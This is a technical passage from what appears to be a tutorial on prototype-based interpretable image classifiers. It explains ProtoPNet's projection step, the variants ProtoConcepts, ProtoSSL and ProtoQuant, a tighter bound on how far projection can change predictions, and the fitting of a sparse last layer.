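The remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), replaces the penalty with a constraint. The prototypes of class $c$ are the columns of a matrix $U_c$ that must satisfy $U_c^{\top}U_c = I$, so each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The set of such matrices is the Stiefel manifold. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set, so after each step the method uses a standard matrix factorisation to restore the right angles. The logit is

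$$v_c = \sum_{k} \sigma_{ck}\, \max_{z}\,(u_{ck}^{\top} z)^2 ,$$

where $u_{ck}$ is the $k$-th prototype and $\sigma_{ck} \ge 0$ is a learned weight. A sparsity penalty sets many of these weights to exactly zero, and most bird images end up using three prototypes out of ten.

Perpendicular prototypes can still respond most strongly to the same place in an image. For example, the patch (1, 1) matches the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally well, so it may be the strongest match for both. AMP therefore adds one penalty for activation maps that spread out and another for maps that overlap.

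With ResNet-50 on cropped birds, AMP reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 86.2% for TesNet. Removing the right-angle constraint lowered AMP's accuracy to 85.2% and its consistency score, which measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different images, from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing the overlap penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. None of the four automatic metrics for explanation quality measures overlap between prototypes. The most direct evidence about overlap comes from a study in which 50 people rated AMP's regions as more distinct than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet.

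Squaring the inner product creates a new problem for "this looks like that", because a patch that points in exactly the opposite direction to a prototype gets the same score as one that points in the same direction, even though the two patches have the lowest possible cosine similarity.

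## Stage two: moving each prototype onto a training patch

After the first stage, each prototype is a list of 128 numbers that was not computed from any photograph, and ProtoPNet has no decoder to turn it into an image. A latent patch from a training photograph can be shown as a picture because it comes from a known position in a known image. Projection, which Chen and colleagues also call a "push", replaces each prototype with the nearest such patch.

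The first stage brings prototypes close to real patches but not exactly onto them. The cluster cost does not act on a prototype that is never the closest one to any image, so some prototypes may have farther to move than others.

### The search

For a prototype $p_j$ of class $k$, let $Z_j$ be the set of all latent patches from all training images of class $k$. The update is

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|_2^2 .$$

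As a procedure:

```
freeze every weight in the network
for each prototype j:
    best[j] = infinity

for each original training image x, with class k:
    compute the feature map of x
    for each prototype j of class k:
        for each grid position (row, column):
            z = latent patch at (row, column)
            d = squared distance between z and p[j]
            if d < best[j]:
                best[j]   = d
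                patch[j]  = z
                source[j] = (x, row, column)

for each prototype j:
    p[j] = patch[j]
```

The weights must stay frozen during the search because otherwise the first and last images would pass through different networks, and their distances would not be comparable. A prototype also equals its training patch only until the features change. If gradient descent resumes, the same photograph produces a different vector, and the prototype can drift from its source, as Willard and colleagues point out. The last projection must therefore come after the last change to the backbone and add-on layers.

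The two stages use different versions of the training set, as Chen, Li and colleagues explain in their released code, *ProtoPNet*. Gradient descent uses the enlarged set of distorted copies, while projection searches only the original photographs. As a result, every prototype's picture is undistorted, and the search is about forty times shorter. A possible drawback is that a prototype that settled near a patch from a distorted copy may have to move farther to reach a patch from an original.

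Each species has about 30 original photographs with 49 patches each, so a prototype has about 1,470 candidates. Restricting the candidates to the prototype's own class keeps the explanation coherent, because a match with a sparrow prototype adds to the sparrow's logit, and part of a wren would make little sense as the justification. For a well-trained head prototype, the restriction probably changes little, since the separation cost has already pushed away the closest patches of other species. It matters more for background prototypes, whose nearest patches come from several classes. The nearest patch of any class may be a leaf behind a bird of another species, and the prototype then has to move to a more distant leaf behind a bird of its own species.

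Chen and colleagues argue that projection adds nothing to the time complexity of training. For each prototype, projection finds the smallest distance over all positions in an image. An ordinary convolutional layer followed by average pooling does a similar amount of computation, since it takes an inner product at every position and averages the results. This argument is about how computation grows with the size of the network, but the actual amount is also small. One projection passes 5,994 photographs through the network and computes about 2.9 million distances, whereas one epoch of the first stage passes about 240,000 distorted copies through the network and also computes gradients for them.

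### What the move does to a score

In the small example, suppose that the class A training patch nearest to $p_2 = (0.2, 0.6)$ is $(0.25, 0.65)$. Projection moves the prototype by

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.071 .$$

The closest patch in the test image is still the top-right one, at $(0.2, 0.8)$. Its squared distance from the prototype falls from 0.04 to $0.05^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.025$, and the similarity score rises from 3.256 to 3.710.

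The score rises only because the prototype moves towards this test patch. If the nearest training patch had been $(0.15, 0.55)$, the prototype would have moved just as far in the opposite direction, and the score would have fallen to 2.795. Projection therefore raises some scores and lowers others, and large enough changes can alter the predicted class.

One could instead leave the prototype where it was and show the nearest training patch as its picture. Zhu and colleagues do something similar with their averaged prototypes. In the example, the user would then see the patch $(0.25, 0.65)$ next to a score of 3.256, although that patch's similarity to the test patch is 3.710. Projection makes the picture and the score agree, but it slightly changes the classifier that gradient descent produced.

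The nearest patch also tends to be a typical one, at least under a simplifying assumption that is not in the ProtoPNet paper. Suppose the cluster cost alone had placed the prototype, at the mean $\bar z$ of the $n$ patches $z_1, \dots, z_n$ around it. For any patch $z$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z - z_i\|_2^2 = n\,\|z - \bar z\|_2^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The patch nearest to the prototype is then also the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, so it is a sensible example. In practice, cross-entropy and the separation cost also move the prototype toward features that set the species apart, so the chosen patch may be more distinctive than representative.

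### Duplicates

Two prototypes of the same class can have the same nearest patch. If class A had another prototype at $(0.3, 0.7)$, it would also be 0.071 from $(0.25, 0.65)$, and projection would move both prototypes there, making them identical even though they started 0.141 apart.

The November 2018 version of the ProtoPNet paper shows this in a photograph of a common tern. The second and third most active common tern prototypes are the same training patch, and each has a weight of 1.323 to its class. Identical prototypes have the same distance to every patch, so they always have the same similarity score $s$. Their joint contribution to the logit is

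$$1.323\,s + 1.323\,s = 2.646\,s,$$

exactly what a single prototype with a weight of 2.646 would contribute. The same addition works for the weights to every other class. Chen and colleagues conclude that duplicates are not a problem, and that the network simply has fewer prototypes than its designer specified.

Duplicate prototypes can make the explanation misleading even though the arithmetic is right, because a user who sees two rows of evidence will probably count two reasons for the decision when there is only one. This matters in the tern example, where the logits for common tern and black tern were very close. Merging duplicates into one row with their combined weight would avoid the confusion without changing any prediction.

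Duplicates also make the nominal number of prototypes a poor guide to how much a user has to read. Willard and colleagues count only distinct prototypes in their sparsity score. For 1×1 prototypes, the score is the number of classes divided by the number of distinct prototypes. A bird network with 2,000 distinct prototypes would score 0.10, and their network with 253 scores 0.79. Prototypes from neighbouring positions in the same photograph still count as distinct, even though their pictures may be nearly the same.

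### From a grid position to a picture

The search records which photograph a prototype came from and where in the grid, but a grid position is not yet a picture. Chen and colleagues produce one as follows:

1. They pass the source photograph through the network and take the prototype's activation map, a 7×7 grid.
2. They enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, 224×224 pixels, which fills in values between the grid positions.
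3. They find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that only 5% of the pixels exceed.
4. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above that value.

The source photograph matches the prototype perfectly at the recorded position, so the map peaks there. Five percent of the pixels is about 2,500, the area of a 50×50 square, so the rectangle is normally larger than the 32×32 square of one grid position. If the high values form two separate spots, the rectangle includes both and everything between them.

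Chen and colleagues also draw a rectangle on the test photograph around the region that resembles the prototype. A percentile depends only on the order of the values in one map, so the procedure produces a rectangle however weak the match. In their red-bellied woodpecker example, the head matches its prototype with a score of 6.499 and the wing matches another with 4.392. A prototype that matched nothing in the photograph and scored 0.1 would also get a rectangle, so a user needs to read the rectangle together with the score.

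### Pixels outside the rectangle

The vector at a grid position depends on a much larger area than the rectangle shows. In VGG-16, tracing the filters back through the layers gives a square of 212×212 pixels for each position, which is almost the whole photograph. Pixels near the centre of the square usually have the most influence.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew its rectangle, using the 90th percentile instead of the 95th. They then changed only the pixels outside the rectangle, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the score as much as possible. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. With VGG-16,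 whose grid positions draw on a smaller area, the score fell by 7.0%.

These changes are deliberately harmful, so they show that outside pixels can affect a match but not how much they do in ordinary photographs. The size of the fall also depends on the similarity function. TesNet's score fell by only 3.4% with ResNet-34, but its inner product is much less steep near a perfect match than ProtoPNet's log similarity, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The drops in accuracy can be compared directly, and they were closer, at 5.8 points for TesNet and 8.2 for ProtoPNet.

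Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise, or added noise to them, to discourage the network from relying on distant context. ProtoPNet's score then fell by only 5.0%, and its accuracy on unchanged photographs rose to 78.6%. They also tried a loss term that compares a prototype's activation map before and after everything outside its active region is blacked out. Using a strong version of this term along with the random covering reduced the fall to 1.7%, but accuracy on unchanged photographs returned to 76.5%. Computing the term also made training take about 40% longer.

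### Several pictures for one prototype

A single training patch leaves open what the match is about. If a prototype's picture shows a red throat, the network may be responding to the colour, the shape of the throat or the boundary between throat and breast. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, address this by giving each prototype several pictures. Their method, ProtoConcepts, replaces the point $p_j$ with a ball that has a learned centre $c_j$ and a learned radius $r_j$. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity:

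$$s_j = \max_{z}\; \min\!\left(\log\frac{\|z - c_j\|_2^2 + 1}{\|z - c_j\|_2^2 + \varepsilon},\; \log\frac{r_j + 1}{r_j + \varepsilon}\right).$$

The paper calls $r_j$ a radius, but in this formula it acts as a squared distance. If $p_2$ in the small example became a ball with centre $(0.2, 0.6)$ and $r = 0.02$, the training patch $(0.25, 0.65)$, at a squared distance of 0.005, would be inside it and score 3.927, like every other patch in the ball. The test patch, at 0.04, would be outside and still score 3.256.

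ProtoConcepts skips projection. After the first stage, the user sees the training patches that each ball contains. A ball with no training patches has no picture, so Ma and colleagues remove it before fitting the last layer.

The loss adds a penalty on large radii, which keeps each ball specific, and extends the cluster cost from the single closest prototype of the image's class to the $k$ closest. The ProtoPNet version uses $k = 10$, so the cost applies to all ten prototypes of the class for every image, and few balls end up empty. Across three backbones, an average of 1,972 to 1,993 of the 2,000 balls contained at least one training patch. Accuracy was almost the same as for ordinary ProtoPNets, at 77.9% against 78.0% on VGG-19 and 80.7% against 80.1% on DenseNet-161.

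The radius needs tuning. Ma and colleagues varied its starting value in a version of ProtoPool, a network in which classes share a pool of 202 prototypes. With a starting value of 4.5, 188 balls contained patches, and removing the others left accuracy at 85.2%. With a value of 4.0, only 61 balls contained patches, and removing the others lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. If the radius is too large, a ball may contain patches with little in common.

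Ma and colleagues tested whether the extra pictures help. For each of ten test photographs, they showed crowd workers the evidence for a network's two most probable classes and asked which class the network had predicted. Workers were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts explanations and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's single pictures. The difference is statistically significant, and the ProtoPNet result is not distinguishable from guessing.

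The pictures also represent the ball less completely than a projected patch represents a prototype. When a test patch is outside the ball, its score depends on its distance to the centre, which usually has no picture. Any training patch in the ball is at most $\sqrt{r_j}$ from the centre, so the pictures are a good guide when the ball is small compared with the distance to the test patch.

### Prototypes learned before their labels

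ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to a class before training begins. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) instead learn prototypes without labels and decide afterwards what each one should represent. They work mainly with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Hospitals have many ECGs, but often without suitable labels.

Their network first learns 1,000 prototypes from a large collection of ECGs. It computes each recording's similarity to every prototype. Training makes these lists of similarities alike for two recordings of the same patient and different for recordings of different patients. An additional loss term keeps the prototypes apart.

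When a labelled dataset becomes available, Song and colleagues score how well prototype $k$ indicates label $l$:

$$q_{kl} = \frac{\text{mean similarity with the label} - \text{mean similarity without it}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}} .$$

They then choose the assignment with the highest total score in which every label gets 14 prototypes and no prototype serves more than one label. This is a standard linear program that can be solved in seconds without retraining the network. On PTB-XL, an ECG dataset with 71 labels, the assignment uses 994 of the 1,000 prototypes in the bank, so some labels may get prototypes that indicate them only weakly.

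Next, projection follows ProtoPNet's rule and moves each prototype to the most similar piece of a training recording with the prototype's assigned label. The restriction to one label matters more here than in ProtoPNet, because no earlier loss term has pulled the prototype towards cases with that label. A logistic regression on the similarity scores then makes the predictions.

Song and colleagues compared this method with ProtoPNet-style training from scratch on six labelled ECG datasets. They scored each by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. With the learned features and prototypes frozen until projection, the new method was slightly better on two datasets and worse on four, including PTB-XL, where it scored 0.881 against 0.900. When they also fine-tuned the network and its assigned prototypes on the labelled data before projection,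 it was better on all six, scoring 0.911 on PTB-XL. Results on sound recordings were less consistent, and for recognising emotions in speech, training from scratch gave 60.6% accuracy and the fine-tuned version 59.1%.

They also asked seven final-year medical students to judge the projected prototypes for 20 PTB-XL cases that both networks had classified correctly. The students rated 91.4% of the prototypes learned without labels as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of those trained from scratch with labels. The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest the test can give with seven people, so all seven favoured the same method. This fits the idea that training with labels draws prototypes towards distinctive cases rather than typical ones. But the prototypes learned without labels came from a much larger collection of recordings, and the students did not see prototypes trained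 with labels on that collection, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

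## When projection can change a prediction

In Theorem 2.1 of the 2019 version of the ProtoPNet paper, Chen and colleagues give conditions under which projection cannot change a correct prediction.

### The theorem

Take an image that the network classifies correctly. For prototype $j$, let $b_j$ be its value before projection and $a_j$ its value afterwards, and let $z_j$ be the image's nearest latent patch to $b_j$. Write $d_j = \|z_j - b_j\|_2$ for the prototype's distance from the image and $r_j = \|a_j - b_j\|_2$ for the length of its move. The theorem assumes four things:

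- After projection, $z_j$ is still the image's nearest patch to the prototype, so max pooling takes the score from the same position.
- Each prototype moves only a little compared with its distance from the image. For some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, prototypes of the correct class satisfy $r_j \le (\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,d_j$ and $d_j \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$. Prototypes of other classes satisfy $r_j \le \theta d_j - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1 - 1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
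- Every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
- Own-class weights are 1 and off-class weights are 0, so a class's logit is the sum of its own prototypes' scores.

Projection then lowers the correct class's logit by at most

$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and it raises any other logit by at most the same amount. If the correct class leads by at least $2\Delta$, the prediction cannot change.

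With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, a correct-class prototype may move by up to 4.9% of its distance from the image. This limit is very small for a close match. In Chen's main example, the clay-colored sparrow's head was about 0.14 from its prototype, so the prototype could move by only 0.007.

The required lead is large. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ always lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must be at least 13.9, whatever $\delta$ is. For comparison, in the 2018 preprint's main example, a Lincoln sparrow gets a logit of 22.749 for its own species and 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow, a lead of 7.858. The theorem does not apply directly to that network, because it had twelve prototypes per class and a fitted last layer.

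The bound also hardly depends on how far the prototypes move. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the permitted moves shrink to zero, but $\Delta$ approaches $10\log 2 = 6.93$. A prototype that does not move cannot change any score, so most of the bound must be slack.

### A tighter bound

The following derivation, which is not in the ProtoPNet paper, removes the slack. Let $D$ be the distance from a prototype to the image's nearest patch before projection, and $D'$ the distance afterwards. From the similarity formula, the score falls by

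$$s - s' = \log\frac{D'^2+\varepsilon}{D^2+\varepsilon} - \log\frac{D'^2+1}{D^2+1}.$$

The score falls only if the distance grows. In that case the second logarithm is positive, and leaving it out can only overstate the fall. The theorem's condition on correct-class prototypes gives $D'^2 \le (1+\delta)D^2$, so the first logarithm is at most $\log(1+\delta)$. The correct class's logit therefore falls by at most

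$$m'\log(1+\delta).$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and ten prototypes, this is 0.95, compared with 7.37 in the theorem.

The extra factor of $2-\delta$ in the published bound is the largest possible value of $D^2+1$ when $D^2 \le 1-\delta$. It comes from treating $D'$ as zero in the second logarithm and as large as possible in the first, although $D'$ cannot take both values at once.

Similar reasoning limits how much an incorrect class's score can rise. The score rises only if the distance shrinks, and the theorem's condition keeps $D'$ above $(1-\theta)D$, so each prototype can raise it by at most $-2\log(1-\theta)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\theta$ is 0.0488, which gives 0.10 per prototype and 1.0 for ten. A lead of 1.95 is therefore enough to keep the prediction unchanged, although the theorem requires 14.7.

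Both limits fit into one formula. If no prototype moves by more than a fraction $\rho$ of its distance from the image, with $\rho < 1$, the prediction is safe whenever the lead exceeds

$$2m'\log\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With ten prototypes per class, the two versions compare as follows:

| $\delta$ | Largest move, as a share of the distance | Required lead, Theorem 2.1 | Required lead, tighter bound |
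|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.8% | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 18.3% | 16.1 | 7.4 |

The tighter bound also does not need the first assumption, the limit $d_j \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$, or the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term. Moving a prototype by $r$ changes its distance to every patch by at most $r$, so the smallest distance also changes by at most $r$, even if a different patch becomes the nearest.

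In practice the weights at this point are 1 and −0.5, which give the same differences between class scores as weights of 1.5 and 0. The required leads grow by a factor of 1.5, to 2.9 for $\delta = 0.1$. The actual leads grow by the same factor, so the same images are guaranteed to keep their predictions.

### Small moves and large ones

In the small example, projection moved $p_2$ by 0.071, or 35% of its distance from the test image. With weights of 1 and 0, class A led by 3.165. If the other prototypes do not move, Theorem 2.1 requires a lead of 3.04, so it only just covers this case. The tighter bound requires a lead of 0.61 because only one prototype moves.

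Projection can change the prediction if it moves a prototype a long way towards a patch of the test image. Suppose that the class B training patch nearest to $p_3 = (0.7, 0.7)$ is $(0.52, 0.52)$. Projection then moves $p_3$ 90% of the way to the test image's bottom-left patch, $(0.5, 0.5)$. The squared distance falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the score rises from 2.601 to 7.014. Class B's logit becomes 8.43, which is more than class A's 7.18. The prediction changes mainly because the log similarity is steep near zero distance.

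This extreme case occurs only if a prototype moves in exactly the wrong direction. If it moves at right angles to the line between it and the patch, the squared distances add, so a move of 10% of the distance raises the squared distance by only 1%. The score then falls by about 0.01, compared with 0.19 for a move of the same length directly away from the patch. Random directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so typical changes may be much smaller than either bound.

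Projection can lower a prototype's score by only a limited amount on the original training photographs of its class. Because projection picks the nearest patch, the prototype never moves farther than its distance from any of those photographs. That distance can therefore at most double, which lowers the prototype's score by at most $\log 4 = 1.39$. This limit doesn't apply to test photographs, and nothing similar limits how much an incorrect class's score can rise.

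### Measured changes in accuracy

Projection barely changed the accuracy of ProtoTree, the decision-tree network. On the bird photographs, accuracy averaged 82.19% before projection and 82.20% afterwards, over five runs. On a dataset of car models it stayed at 86.58%. The prototypes were already very close to real patches, at average distances of 0.002 for the birds and 0.0005 for the cars. The tree's branching rule encourages this, because it sends an image to the right with probability $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch of the image. A confident match, with a probability near 1, therefore needs a distance close to zero.

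ProtoPNet's prototypes can end up much farther away. *ProtoSolo* (2025), which introduces a network that scores each class by its single best-matching prototype, also tests ProtoPNet with and without projection:

| | Distance to nearest training features, without projection | Accuracy with projection (%) | Accuracy without projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 1.36 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
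| ProtoPNet, cars | 1.16 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 0.01 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| ProtoSolo, cars | 0.01 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Theorem 2.1 would cover few images, if any, in these ProtoPNets. Its two conditions on correct-class prototypes together limit each prototype's move to about 0.17, whatever $\delta$ is, and the measured distances are roughly seven to eight times that. The accuracy gap on the birds is still only 0.6 points, so a network can fail the theorem's conditions and lose little accuracy.

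The 3.8-point gap on the cars is harder to interpret because the table compares separately trained networks, not one network before and after projection. ProtoPNet's accuracies with projection also match the published figures for a ResNet-34 backbone, although *ProtoSolo*'s experiments used ResNet-50. The better backbone may explain some or all of the gap, especially since the cars have the larger gap but the smaller distance.

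Willard and colleagues note that projection can reduce accuracy early in training and that the effect stabilizes later. An ordinary stopping rule, which ends training when accuracy stops improving, could therefore end it too soon. They instead measure validation accuracy just before and just after each projection, and stop training only when neither figure has beaten its previous best for three projections in a row.

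*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) likewise calls a well-trained first stage crucial for keeping the loss at projection small. It cites Theorem 2.1 for the claim that small moves are unlikely to affect performance. The claim is reasonable, but the tighter bound supports it better than the published one, which stays large even when no prototype moves. The paper's network, ProtoViT, also uses cosine similarity, which the theorem does not cover. With cosine similarity, if patches and prototypes have length 1, moving a prototype by $r$ changes its cosine with any patch by at most $r$, however close the match was.

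Anyone training a ProtoPNet can measure how projection affects accuracy, because the released code saves the network before and after projection and stores the test accuracy with each copy, as *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) describes. If accuracy drops sharply after projection, the prototypes probably need more training or more patches to choose from. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) defines projection over a separate "projection dataset", which usually, but not necessarily, consists of training images. Adding images to that set can shorten the distance a prototype moves but never lengthen it.

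### ProtoQuant: a codebook instead of projection

Jia and colleagues still use projection, but *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out. Its network keeps the backbone frozen and learns a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors that serve as prototypes for all classes.

The first training stage uses no labels. It matches each latent patch to the code with the highest cosine similarity, and gradient descent moves that code towards the patch while the rest of the network stays frozen. Like $R_2$ in the autoencoder classifier, this pulls each code towards the average of its patches. The second stage freezes the codes too and trains only a new last layer with non-negative weights. At each grid position, a softmax over the cosines ensures that a higher score for one code lowers the scores of the others. Max pooling then keeps each code's highest score across the grid.

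The codes do not move between the two stages, so the last layer does not have to compensate for a sudden change. But the codes are not training patches, and the user sees only the patches nearest to each code. Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data, which is true in a looser sense than for ProtoPNet's prototypes.

ProtoQuant's accuracy is close to that of the original classifiers:

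| Dataset and backbone | Original classifier (%) | ProtoQuant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 82.5 |
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Birds, DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 77.86 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.87 |

Few prototype networks work on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results are more notable than the bird results. In bird classification with ResNet-50, ProtoQuant is less accurate than ProtoPool, which reached 85.5%.

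In one experiment, Janusz and colleagues replaced every patch vector with the nearest code in a list and passed the result to the original classification layer, to measure how much accuracy fell. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on the bird images, accuracy was 84.6% with 500 codes and 87.8% with 128,000, compared with 88.4% for the unmodified network. A longer list gives closer replacements and a smaller drop in accuracy, and one would expect the same of projection.

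The paper says that ProtoQuant prevents "prototype drift", a term it uses partly to mean changes in a prototype's activation when the image is altered. In Sacha and colleagues' test, which changes pixels outside the highlighted region, ProtoQuant's accuracy fell by 1.7 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.35 with DeiT-Small, while ProtoPNet's fell by 8.2 with the older ResNet-34. These figures compare accuracy before and after the pixels change, so they don't measure the effect of projection. The codes are also not clearly easier to interpret than ProtoPNet's prototypes. On average, 47% of the ten test patches most similar to a code showed the same body part, compared with 46% for a ProtoPNet prototype.

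The frozen codes also make explanations long, because each class needs many of them to reach high accuracy. With ConvNeXt-Tiny and 3,000 codes, accuracy on the birds was 87.8% when each class could use every code, but 67.2% when each class kept only its ten strongest, the number ProtoPNet uses. Tuning the codes after this pruning raised accuracy to 86.1%, but the codes are then no longer fixed, so it is less certain that they still resemble real patches.

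## Stage three: fitting a sparse last layer and reading the scores

After projection, every prototype equals a training patch, but the last layer still has its starting weights, 1 to a prototype's own class and −0.5 to every other class. The third stage adjusts these 400,000 weights and freezes everything else, so the prototypes stay equal to their patches. Chen and colleagues minimise

$$\text{average cross-entropy} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m}\; \sum_{k \,\neq\, \text{class of } p_j} |w_{kj}| .$$

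The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the 398,000 off-class weights. Own-class weights carry no penalty. For the birds, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, and the optimizer is Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. For the mammograms, $\lambda$ is 0.001.

The purpose is to bring the off-class weights close to zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this bird is a sparrow because it is not a wren". *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the same design to recordings of brain activity, gives the same reason. Its network should choose a class because distinguishing features are present rather than by elimination.

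Some researchers want the network to classify by elimination. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* describes NP-ProtoPNet, a 2021 variant for detecting Covid-19 in X-rays, which treats positive and negative evidence as equally important. The drawback is that the negative evidence can dominate. Such a network may pick class D mainly because the image clearly doesn't look like A, B or C, even though it matches D only mildly.

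The fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. With the features and prototypes frozen, each training image has fixed similarity scores, so the logits are linear in the weights. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and the absolute values in the sparsity penalty are convex too. The last layer is still fitted with Adam, a form of gradient descent. The first stage has no such guarantee because the scores change during training.

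### Why the penalty gives zeros

The L1 penalty pushes a weight toward zero with the same strength, $\lambda$, however small the weight is. A squared penalty, $\lambda w^2$, has a slope of $2\lambda w$, so its push weakens as the weight approaches zero. As *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* explains, a squared penalty therefore shrinks weights without eliminating them, while L1 sets some exactly to zero.

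Whether an off-class weight stays at zero depends on the slope of the cross-entropy there, which is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\pi_k(x_i) - t_k(x_i)\big)\, s_j(x_i),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. If this average lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001, the penalty outweighs it and the best value is zero. A wren prototype therefore keeps a weight to the sparrow class only if its scores help enough to correct the network's mistakes about sparrows.

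Adam doesn't land on exact zeros. Near zero, the penalty's pull changes direction whenever the weight changes sign, so the weight hovers around zero in small steps. Chen and colleagues therefore ask only for weights of approximately zero. The algorithm in Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani's *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (2010) does give exact zeros. It updates one weight at a time, then moves the new value towards zero by the amount of the penalty, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than the penalty. Adam also moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so going from −0.5 to 0 takes about 5,000 steps.

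### Shifting weights without changing predictions

Every off-class weight can be set to zero without changing the starting class probabilities, provided the own-class weights are set to 1.5. In the small example, using the scores from before projection, class A's probability is 0.991 with either these weights or the starting ones.

Adding a constant $t$ to all the weights of any one prototype $j$, including its own-class weight, also changes every logit by the same amount, $t\,s_j$, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Friedman and colleagues point out this freedom in ordinary multi-class regression, where a penalty on the weights determines which of the equivalent solutions is used.

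What this implies for ProtoPNet is not in the ProtoPNet paper but takes only a short derivation. Each bird prototype has 199 off-class weights. Suppose that 120 of them are negative and 79 are positive. Adding a tiny constant to all the prototype's weights brings the 120 closer to zero and takes the 79 farther away, so the penalty falls while the cross-entropy stays the same. The original weights were therefore not optimal. The penalty can't be improved in this way only when zero is a median of the prototype's off-class weights:

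$$\operatorname{median}\{\,w_{kj} : k \neq \text{class of } p_j\,\} = 0 .$$

So at the optimum, at most 99 of the 199 off-class weights are negative, at most 99 are positive, and at least one is exactly zero.

The penalty on the starting weights is 398,000 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 19.9, whereas guessing uniformly among 200 species gives a cross-entropy of only 5.3. Adding 0.5 to every weight removes the whole penalty without changing any prediction. Much of the apparent change from negative to positive reasoning is therefore a change in the weights that doesn't affect the predictions.

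With two classes, the shift accounts for all of the sparsity. Each prototype has only one off-class weight, which is its own median, so every off-class weight is zero at the optimum. In a network that separates benign from malignant tumours, perfect sparsity therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, and it isn't evidence of whether the network reasons by elimination. With three or more classes, a prototype's off-class weights can still differ from each other. If a wren prototype has a weight of −0.5 to the sparrow class and 0 to the gull class, a wren-like patch lowers the sparrow score relative to the gull score, and no shift can remove that difference.

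The shift also affects how to measure interpretability. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) includes the ratio of negative to positive weights among its interpretability measures and treats a lower ratio as better. But adding 0.5 to the starting weights reduces that ratio from a large number to zero without changing any probabilities. In any linear last layer followed by softmax, adding a large enough constant to each prototype's weights makes them all non-negative and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A more informative measure would be how much a prototype's off-class weights differ from one another.

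Negative weights do have a meaning of their own when an image can have several labels. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, turns each logit into a separate probability, so adding the same amount to every logit changes the predictions. Schlinge and colleagues note that this loss tends to produce negative weights for labels that are absent from an image, which conflicts with the L1 penalty. They instead use a margin loss, which compares the logits of present and absent labels.

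The objective may also have no minimum. If the own-class weights alone classify every training image correctly, doubling them lowers the cross-entropy without adding any penalty, and each further doubling does the same. In the small example, own-class weights of 3 would raise class A's probability to 0.9999. Friedman and colleagues describe weights growing without limit in this way and prevent it by keeping some penalty on every weight. ProtoPNet doesn't penalize its own-class weights, so their final size may depend on how long the fitting lasts.

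### Points and totals

Once the layer is fitted, the network's calculation can be written out as a score sheet. Each similarity score times its weight gives a number of points, and the points for a class add up to its logit. With own-class weights of 1.5 and off-class weights of 0, the small example gives:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ (A) | 3.927 | 1.5 | 5.89 |
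| $p_2$ (A) | 3.256 | 1.5 | 4.88 |
| **Total for A** | | | **10.77** |
| $p_3$ (B) | 2.601 | 1.5 | 3.90 |
| $p_4$ (B) | 1.417 | 1.5 | 2.13 |
| **Total for B** | | | **6.03** |

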